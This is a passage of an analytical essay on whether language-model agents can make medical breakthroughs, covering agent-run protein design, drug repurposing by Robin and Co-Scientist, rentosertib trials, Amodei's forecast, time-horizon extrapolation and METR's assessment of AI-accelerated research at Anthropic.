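Agents can already do some of the work that follows an experiment. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. Claude decoded one file, which was in an undocumented format, and checked the result against the instrument's totals for 2,664 scans. It estimated the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. For the other file, it suggested repeating the measurement with heavy water to see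 which signals would disappear, which the laboratory had independently done. Claude first concluded that four signals had disappeared, but corrected this to two after checking its work.

This was a single routine sample, and people had prepared it. But an agent may not need to handle samples itself, because it can buy much of the practical skill. Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins in an automated laboratory, accepts designs from agents over the internet and returns measurements of how well the proteins bind. This works for standard experiments that the laboratory has already perfected, but it doesn't help much when the experiment is new, for example when a disease has no good cell model and someone has to spend two years developing one.

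### Where an agent's understanding lies

Once an agent can call on other models and a laboratory, no single system has to understand all the biochemistry. Suppose an agent working on the toxic compound suspects, from the literature, that a certain liver enzyme causes the toxicity. A protein model predicts how the compound binds to the enzyme, and the agent designs 200 variants. A docking program, which estimates how well a small molecule fits into a pocket in a protein, then ranks them. The best ones should still fit the drug's target but not the enzyme. A laboratory makes 20 of these and tests them on liver cells.

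The protein model encodes knowledge of protein shapes, and the docking program encodes rules for judging a fit. The agent, rather than either tool, supplies the idea that a poor fit to this enzyme would make the drug safer. Whether that idea is right depends on what happens in the liver, which the agent can learn only from laboratory results.

Suppose four of the 200 compounds are both safe and effective. If the agent picks 20 at random, it has a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. If the docking program triples each good compound's chance of selection, from 10% to 30%, the agent's chance rises to 76%. But if the agent suspects the wrong enzyme, the ranking may be no better than random, and there may be no good compound among the 200. A better docking program would not help then. The outcome depends much more on whether the agent uses its tools on the right problem than on whether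 it could have done their calculations itself.

Shanehsazzadeh's experiment tested an arrangement like this on an easier problem, designing small proteins that bind to a target. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received the names of the targets, a computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words. Over 24 to 48 hours they read about each target, chose which part of it to bind, installed and ran open-source protein models, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. No person influenced the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins.

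Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their target, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to 15%, but that average comes from a public database of projects with other targets and methods. The competition for a protein called RBX1 is a closer comparison. Nine of its 245 designs bound RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design also bound more tightly, occupying half of its target molecules at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the competition's winner. At 10 nanomolar, Claude's design would occupy 72% of the targets and the winner's 18%. But Claude had an advantage because its reading list included a report on the RBX1 competition.

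Some of the understanding in this experiment came from the prompt, about a third of which was scientific guidance from experts on how to choose a binding site, which tools to use and how to rank the designs. The rest of the prompt was mainly about managing a long project. The protein models also supplied some of the understanding. Claude's ranking of its designs had an average precision of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the protein models' score alone and 0.35 for a random order, so Claude's own judgement didn't measurably improve the ranking. It may have helped more in choosing binding sites and combining tools. But none of the campaigns ran the same tools from a fixed script, so the experiment can't separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools.

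The combination also failed without warning. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, although they scored only slightly lower than designs for targets where many succeeded. On TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, Opus 4.8 found binders while the generally stronger Mythos Preview found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Claude never saw the lab results, so it couldn't learn from either failure. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a success rate of nearly 50%, though on a different set of 12 targets.

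How the understanding was divided hardly matters for finding a binder, because experts can write down how to run such a project and anyone can reuse their prompt. It would matter for a disease that nobody understands. No expert could write a comparable 16,000-word prompt, and no reliable score would exist to rank the ideas, so the missing knowledge would have to come from the agent's reasoning or from new experiments.

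Agents may also be able to build some of the tools they lack. Mythos 5 worked largely independently for more than a week, collecting data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and training a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. Anthropic reports that this model outperformed one published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. Recognising a type of cell is much easier than predicting its response to a drug, and the data already existed. Still, Du expected specialists to lead the development of such models, and an agent did most of the work on this one.

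### Whether language is enough

In January 2025, Sam Rodriques argued in *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology* that language has to be at the centre of any AI that makes discoveries in biology. He runs FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds agents of this kind. Specialised models need a fixed format, such as one protein sequence in and another out, and real discoveries rarely fit one. In one published example, melanoma cells in mice released a fatty substance that stopped one kind of immune cell from activating another. Neither a protein model nor a model of a single cell can represent that finding. A simulation of every atom in the animal could, but nobody is close to being able to run one. Natural language can already represent the finding, since biologists used it to report the discovery.

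The argument shows that language can express any finding, but expressing a finding is different from predicting it. The sentence about melanoma doesn't specify how much of the substance it takes to stop the immune cells, or whether the same thing happens in people. A model could write a thousand equally plausible sentences about other substances, most of them false. Only data can identify the true ones, which is the strength of Du's case for simulators.

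In practice the two positions are compatible. Rodriques wants language agents to use tools such as AlphaFold, and also favours training models on language together with proteins and DNA. Du also wants language models and simulators to work together. They disagree mainly about what holds biology back. Rodriques thinks it is the lack of a format that can connect everything, while Du thinks it is the lack of good simulators and the data to train them. The virus-shell result suggests that models can learn more from text than Du's division implies, at least about simple molecular traits. The evidence on whole cells favours Du, because data about interventions improved predictions, and most possible interventions have never been tried, so no text describes their results.

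### The biochemistry half of premise 3

The biochemistry half of premise 3 is out of date where molecules are concerned. An agent with protein models and a good prompt can design binding proteins about as well as specialists, and it doesn't matter much that some of the skill belongs to its tools. The premise is probably true for cells and diseases. But specialised models also predict how cells behave poorly, and human scientists don't understand most common diseases well enough to say what an untried drug will do. They have still found treatments for some of these diseases through partial understanding and many experiments.

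A lack of deep understanding therefore can't be what separates language models from the people who have made medical breakthroughs. For the argument to work, agents would have to understand disease less well than good specialists do, by enough to matter. That is plausible, given how much specialists learn from years with patients and failed experiments, but scores on *LABBench2* and LifeSciBench don't establish it. In a fair test, agents and specialists would predict the effects of the same untried interventions in diseased tissue, and the agents could use their tools.

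## Medical discovery: what agents have contributed and what slows it

Agents, like human scientists, might find treatments without fully understanding a disease. By December 2026, language-model agents had identified existing drugs that had useful effects on human cells in the laboratory. No treatment proposed by an agent is known to have helped patients in a trial, though drugs from more specialised AI have got further.

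| Stage | Results that reached it | Who or what made the main scientific choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread among bacteria | Language-model agents, after people had found the same answer |
| Cells in a dish | Ripasudil for a common cause of blindness, vorinostat for liver scarring | Language-model agents, while people ran the experiments |
| Animals | Rentosertib for scarring in several organs | Specialised models and company scientists |
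| Early trial | Rentosertib (encouraging), VRG50635 for the nerve disease ALS (failed) | Specialised models and company scientists |
| Late trial | Zasocitinib for psoriasis (succeeded), rentosertib (under way) | For zasocitinib, people had already established the target |
| Approval | None | |

### Hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of agents built on the company's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the agents repeatedly generate, debate and improve hypotheses. In one test, Co-Scientist had to explain how a family of mobile DNA elements spreads among bacteria, a problem that had taken a team at Imperial College London more than a decade to solve. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that it reached the team's explanation within days. The speed is impressive, but the people who set the problem already knew that it had an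 answer and which facts mattered, and part of the team's decade presumably went into finding that out.

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, tested an agent called OpenScientist on five problems that scientists had defined. The agent used proteins in the blood to build a model that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data the researchers had withheld. The model can help identify who is likely to die, but not which treatments would save them. The agent also proposed a mechanism for part of the damage in Alzheimer's disease, but this is still a hypothesis.

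### Drugs that work in a dish

Given only the name of a disease, FutureHouse's agent Robin identified a drug that affects human cells (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). The disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might be involved, and had a language model compare them in pairs. It chose to focus on a layer of cells behind the retina that normally swallows waste but does so less well in patients. It then proposed measuring how much these cells swallow, reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 existing drugs.

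People tested the top five. One was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that made the cells swallow more. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound affected, then proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin calculated that it increased swallowing 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, but a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase.

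Ripasudil has an effect in both analyses, but the estimates of its size differ more than fourfold. Some disagreement is normal because this kind of analysis requires judgement about which cells to count, but a gap this large could change a decision about whether to start a trial. Robin can run ten analyses of the same data and combine them, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten share.

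Robin chose the mechanism, the test and the drugs, the decisions that matter most for the claim. But experts wrote the instructions for its data analysis, and people had to turn its outlines into usable protocols. They also used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get, in place of the material Robin had chosen for the cells to swallow. A manager with no training in biology couldn't have done all this, so Robin did not work alone in the sense the claim requires.

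The scientific step was also fairly short. A published paper had already reported that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells to swallow more, and ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. But short steps like this could undermine premise 1, because people often take years to make them. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. By 2010 scientists understood its action well, and its ability to protect hearing follows from that action, but they needed another ten years and a large screening experiment to discover it. For ketamine the delay was 22 years. These connections succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally reasonable ones that failed.

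The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz asked Co-Scientist for three existing medicines that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. He picked two more himself because they featured prominently in the research literature. According to Google DeepMind, he tested all five on live human liver cells, and his own two showed no benefit. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that came from Co-Scientist's suggestions, reduced scarring. PsyPost reports that Peltz was talking to companies about a trial and still gathering data on whether the drug can reduce established scarring, which is what many patients would need.

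Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Even if all three of its suggestions had worked and both of his had failed, three successes spread at random among the five drugs would produce that result one time in ten.

*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and both teams intend to always keep a scientist involved. In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine sees a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", which is still short of AI carrying out every step.

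### Robotic laboratories

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist can now plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write scientific papers, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026). The company tested these abilities in three fields, including making new materials and designing an AI model for medical use, neither of which requires handling living tissue.

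Living tissue is much harder for robots to handle. Jacob Kimmel told Transformer that a factory robot can repeat one programmed sequence, while a biologist makes many small decisions from faint signals. Transformer's examples are holding a wriggling mouse pup and feeling that an electrode has gone in wrongly. An agent doesn't need robots for this work if it can direct people, as a professor directs graduate students. Robots' limitations therefore make research by agents slower and more expensive, but don't prevent it.

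Better robots would not remove all the delay. If cells need three weeks to grow, a robot that works day and night can run more experiments at once but can't finish any of them sooner. An agent that needs each result before it can plan the next experiment gets at most 17 rounds a year. Each result may also give only part of the answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the feedback that agents have to learn from as "sparse, delayed, and noisy".

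### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the strongest claim of any drug to have come from AI. It is intended for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), an often fatal disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how one set of AI methods picked the enzyme TNIK as the target and another generated a molecule that blocks it. The molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and 78 healthy volunteers then tolerated it in a first trial. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years.

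Insilico then tested the drug in 71 patients in China. Equal numbers received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The trial met its main goal of checking safety, although there were rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those who took the placebo. The difference of about 119 mL is well above the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider meaningful to patients.

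But with only about 18 patients in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. If individual changes vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 180 mL, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 mL to 236 mL. The trial also had three dose groups, and if all three doses were equally good, chance alone would typically put the best-performing group about 36 mL above their true average.

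The next trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. McTiernan reports a plan to enroll 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics for 52 weeks of treatment, with yearly loss of breathing volume as the main outcome. If half the patients take the drug, the margin of error in the example falls from 118 mL to about 39 mL, although results over a full year will probably vary more.

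If rentosertib succeeds, it will count as a major medical breakthrough. It still won't refute the claim, because specialised AI models found its target, TNIK, and designed the molecule, and no language-model agent is known to have directed the programme.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) announces a further result, based on six "ageing clocks" that estimate biological age from proteins. The clocks are surrogate endpoints. A drug that treats a serious lung disease might well shift proteins that change with age, but this would not show that it extends life.

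### Other drugs in trials

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval than rentosertib. World Pharma Today's *AI Crafted Pill Succeeds Trials of Plaque Psoriasis Patients* describes it as developed using AI and reports that more than half of the patients in two late-stage trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) describes a direct comparison in which zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for an existing drug, Sotyktu. The US drug regulator, the FDA, should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib.

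Zasocitinib, which many people will probably call the first AI drug if the FDA approves it, acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, a drug on sale since 2022. AI was therefore not needed to discover that blocking this protein helps patients. Its contribution would be a better molecule, and designing molecules was already what AI did best in drug discovery.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that VRG50635, an ALS treatment that Verge Genomics identified with AI, did not get beyond an early trial. It also finds that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase I, the first stage of human testing, but that the advantage may not last into later stages. That would make sense, because AI predicts how molecules behave much better than it predicts how diseases behave. Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule and how their bodies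 process it, while later phases test whether acting on the target helps against the disease.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

### From a good idea to a treatment

The first obstacle for any new drug is choosing a target. A molecule can block an enzyme perfectly and still not help the patient if the enzyme is a result of the disease rather than a cause. Before TNIK, researchers had proposed many targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) that looked promising but did not lead to effective treatments. Tests in cells and animals can rule out some wrong targets, but often the first reliable test is a phase II trial, which looks for signs of benefit in patients.

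Toxicity is somewhat easier to predict. The physician Emilia Javorsky said in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that AI already predicts it well, because companies have large libraries of compounds with known effects on people. Rare harms are harder to predict. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 160 people has only a 15% chance of including at least one such injury.

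Then a company has to recruit patients. Rentosertib's trial needs an average of seven from each of its 47 centres. If each centre enrols one patient every two months, recruitment will take about 14 months, and the last patient will finish treatment a year later, around November 2028. Other trials are larger, such as the phase III trial of nerandomilast, another IPF drug, which enrolled 1,177 people in 36 countries (AJMC, 2025).

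How long researchers must follow each patient depends on the disease. A year is enough to measure the loss of lung function in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. A cancer trial that measures whether patients stay free of the disease for five years needs at least that long to produce a full result, however well the drug works.

Approval itself can be quick. Zasocitinib's priority review should take about six months. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after its maker applied. Replacing a six-month review with a 40-day one saves less than five months of a process that Bilodeau says can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. The FDA is also trying to save time earlier in the process, and Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) describes two trials that send results to the agency as they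 come in.

### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test, and 95% of drugs that enter trials fail. Mahajan gives that failure rate for cancer drugs. His company uses AI to predict which patients will respond to a treatment, and he would count reducing the rate to 70% as success.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approved drugs per 100 that enter trials |
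|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 5 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 7 | 5 |
| Trials take half as long | 7.5 | 5 |
| Failure rate falls to 70% | 11 | 30 |

If discovery were instant, the path to a new drug would be 36%, or four years, shorter, which would matter a great deal to people who are ill now. But after that one-time gain, new drugs would arrive at the same rate as before unless companies could also run more trials. Cutting the failure rate to 70% would save no time on any single drug, but it would produce six times as many drugs from the same number of trials. An agent that produces candidates at the ordinary speed and is right more often is therefore more valuable than one that only produces them very quickly.

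Choosing patients who are likely to respond can also help, without any change to the drug. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If a drug works in only one patient in five, the average effect in a mixed group is a fifth of the effect in responders, and the trial needs about 25 times as many people. A test that identified responders in advance could shrink a trial that would otherwise be too large to be practical. Mahajan gives the example of an FDA-approved model from the company Artera AI that predicts which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. Artera trained the model on samples from earlier phase III trials, so it depended on years of data that others had collected.

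Drug companies expect more modest gains than AI companies do. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* reports that Novartis's chief executive expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade. That one-third reduction is close to what instant discovery alone would achieve in the example.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes a much larger prediction, that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre and thought could arrive as early as 2026. The forecast is compatible with the claim about current language models because it could still come true later if weaker systems produce no breakthroughs.

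Amodei imagines this AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments, direct people or robots to carry them out and invent new methods. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

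He offers several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could have made many of them earlier. For example, they had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, which means many teams could work on them at once.

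The CRISPR case fits the delays in repurposing that Ghareeb and colleagues found, and together they are decent evidence that people overlook good ideas. The point about repeated success is weaker, because a scientist who has made one famous discovery gets more money, better students and more freedom, and would probably make more discoveries than others even without being more skilled. Once somebody has made a discovery, it is also much easier to see that it was possible earlier.

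Amodei accepts that experiments on cells can take weeks and experiments on people can take years, that good data are scarce, and that living systems are extremely complicated. Because of these limits, he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He expects AI to get around some of them over time, for example by finding laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

Trials are the most difficult part of the forecast. If they still took seven years, a drug discovered in the fourth year of a ten-year period would not be ready by the end of it, and any work that depended on seeing the drug succeed in patients could not begin. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well.

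The arithmetic partly supports him. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients, so a trial could enroll 80 people instead of 320 and recruit them much faster. But COVID was also unusually quick to study because so many people were catching it. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds would take many years to test, even if it worked in everyone, unless doctors had an early marker they could trust.

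Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The commenter sees no argument that progress will stop there. Amodei argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run. That is plausible for clinical trials, but less so for choosing drug targets, because much better choices could avoid many failed trials.

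### Data, biology and institutions

Javorsky disputes the assumption that medicine is held back by a lack of intelligence. She cites estimates that the doubling time of medical knowledge has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, while the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. She also says there are already more trained scientists than laboratories can support.

Drug approval numbers are consistent with this. Ghareeb and colleagues report about 50 new drugs a year in the US over the past decade. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, a pace of about 60 a year, which is slightly higher but far from a tenfold increase. Moran, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, reports that the Stanford developers of the research agent Biomni started from a similar worry that discovery is getting slower and more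 expensive while data grow exponentially. However, more papers do not mean more intelligence. Approvals could also stay flat because nobody can read and connect so many papers, in which case agents like Robin would help.

Javorsky also argues that biology has no first principles for an AI to reason from, and that simulating even a minute of a person's biology is infeasible. These are good objections to the idea that an AI could work out a cure by reasoning alone, but not to Amodei's virtual biologist, which would run experiments.

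She also compares more than $540 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. The comparison is relevant to how best to fund cancer research, but not to what a language model can do.

Transformer's main concern is the shortage of data on how diseases develop. Existing records are often in old notebooks or leave out important details. The AI companies seem to agree that data are a constraint. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in San Francisco in the spring of 2026, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all asking biotechnology companies for drug data.

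Transformer also quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, on why better drugs may not speed up trials. Even if a drug is more likely to work, showing that it extends life takes just as long. She wants more early trials in people, and both she and Amodei want markers that show sooner whether a drug works. But researchers can only validate a marker by comparing it with what eventually happens to patients, which takes trials as slow as today's.

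David Ricks has complained that language models handle chemistry and biology poorly. Angelo reports that in the same interview he made the broader complaint that people too, with or without AI, are "sort of like a toddler in the language of biology". A better model could overcome the first problem, but any intelligence would initially face the second, because the knowledge doesn't yet exist.

| Objection | Is it about the ability of current models? | Would it bind any intelligence? |
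|---|---|---|
| Language models are weak at biology (Ricks) | Yes | No |
| Robots are too clumsy for much laboratory work (Kimmel) | Partly | No, if people do the work or robots improve |
| The necessary data do not exist (Transformer, Javorsky) | No | Yes at first, though a better scientist would need fewer experiments |
| Patients take years to show a benefit (Teslo) | No | Yes, except where a trustworthy early marker exists |
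| Money and laboratory space are short (Javorsky) | No | Yes, until people or governments provide more |

The best-supported objections are those that would constrain any intelligence, but they do the least to establish the claim, because they imply that every breakthrough will be slow, including those by human scientists and by much stronger AI. Establishing the claim requires a reason why a different kind of system would succeed where language models fail, and only the first objection and part of the second provide one.

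### Premise 1 and the forecast so far

Nothing has yet refuted premise 1, that a breakthrough needs long chains of dependent work and new findings. But ripasudil and vorinostat show that agents can get from published papers to a plausible treatment in a few steps. Both are a long way from helping patients, and most drugs at this stage go no further. The remaining work is mostly animal studies and trials, which take a long time but which people already know how to run. If one of the drugs succeeds, the length of its testing won't be evidence that discovering it required deep understanding.

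The prediction that current language models will not produce a breakthrough has also held. Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, asks where the results are, and Amodei, in a post quoted by Transformer, accepts that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Piper also recalls that a widely shared paper, which reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, turned out to be a fraud. That is a good reason to ask for results in patients rather than reports of faster research.

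The lack of a breakthrough is only weak evidence for the claim, because Robin's first results came out in May 2025. Suppose someone thought in 2025 that the claim had a 50% chance of being true and that, if it was false, there was a 2% chance of a proven breakthrough by the end of 2026. Seeing none by then should raise their confidence in the claim only from 50% to 50.5%.

A controlled trial of ripasudil in people with macular degeneration would test the claim more directly than rentosertib's trial will, even though rentosertib is years ahead. A language-model agent proposed ripasudil as a treatment, working mainly from published papers and a few experiments on cells. If the drug slowed the loss of sight, premise 1 would be very hard to defend.

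## Whether continued growth will close the gap

A trial of ripasudil would take years, and developers would release many stronger models in the meantime. Someone can therefore accept that current models fall short of a medical breakthrough and still expect later models to produce one. People who expect this soon usually point to how fast agents' time horizons have grown.

### The argument from extrapolation

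The argument has three premises:

1. Time horizons will keep doubling about as fast as they have recently.
2. Success at METR's tasks is a good guide to success at real work.
3. Agents that can do long tasks with checkable answers can also do research.

If all three are true, we can calculate when agents will be able to do months of research. The longest horizon that METR reported in November was 27 hours. A person works about 167 hours in a month, which is 6.2 times as long. The horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach that, which takes 9.5 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. The table repeats the calculation for other goals, and for the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025.

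| Goal | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) at 50% success | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) at 50% success | 22 months | 43 months |
| A work-month at 80% success | 18 to 21 months | 35 to 42 months |
| A work-month at 99% success | 31 to 50 months | 61 to 96 months |

The last two rows assume that the ratios between horizons at different success rates will stay the same, though nobody has measured the ratio for 99%. On the faster trend, agents would finish month-long software tasks half the time by about September 2027, and 99% of the time by some point between mid-2029 and early 2031.

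Premise 2 can be wrong by a large constant factor without changing these dates, or the conclusion, much. In METR's small comparison, contractors took up to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If agents need the maintainers' level of skill, an 18-fold correction delays every date on the faster trend by 15 months. Correcting instead for the 33-fold gap that Naam calculated between METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal ones would delay them by 18 months.

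A difference in growth rates matters far more. Suppose agents can now do open-ended research that takes an expert one hour. That length will reach a work-month in a little over two years if it doubles every 3.6 months, but in more than seven years if it doubles every 12 months. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, where the evidence of transfer from checkable tasks is mixed. The calculation also omits the time that physical experiments take.

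Agents may not need a year-long horizon to complete a year-long project. Cotra points out that several people can divide a month-long software project, even though they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If all very long projects divide well, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going, with some acting as managers. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. On the faster trend, agents would reach a horizon of two work-months in about 13 months. Dividing the work would help less with the toxic compound.

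### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI may be speeding up AI progress, in which case future doubling times could be shorter than past ones. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

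The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

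Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One researcher told them people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

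METR judged in its report that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers saw signs that AI might do so soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted it heavily, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Unreleased models' scores make a lasting change in pace more likely.

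The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the speed-up but proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. Nostalgebraist observes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025. Each company had one doubling, so Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same improvement in training, arriving later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak.

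If better training methods caused the change, Anthropic's progress could continue at the new rate without getting any faster, but if AI assistance caused it, stronger models should speed up progress again. METR partly combines the two explanations, since it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If the rate rises again during 2027 without a new training method to explain it, that would favour METR's account of the change.

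### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

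Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so improvement in methods rises with the square root of the researchers' output. Tripling the improvement therefore requires nine times the output. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up many of the easier ideas.

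Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls in October, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Twelve times the output would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, assuming equal shares for compute and methods and leaving out the correction for harder ideas.

The agreement is weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey, partly for its small sample, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later survey, and asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

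Thomas Kwa of METR used code instead of surveys to estimate how much researchers' output had grown (Kwa, 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that researchers' output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

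Under the same simple model, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast if researchers' output had only doubled, which would be hard to see in noisy test scores. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a similar speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a modest AI-driven speed-up in AI progress to a doubling of its pace, and the case for a doubling depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

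### What Google DeepMind reported

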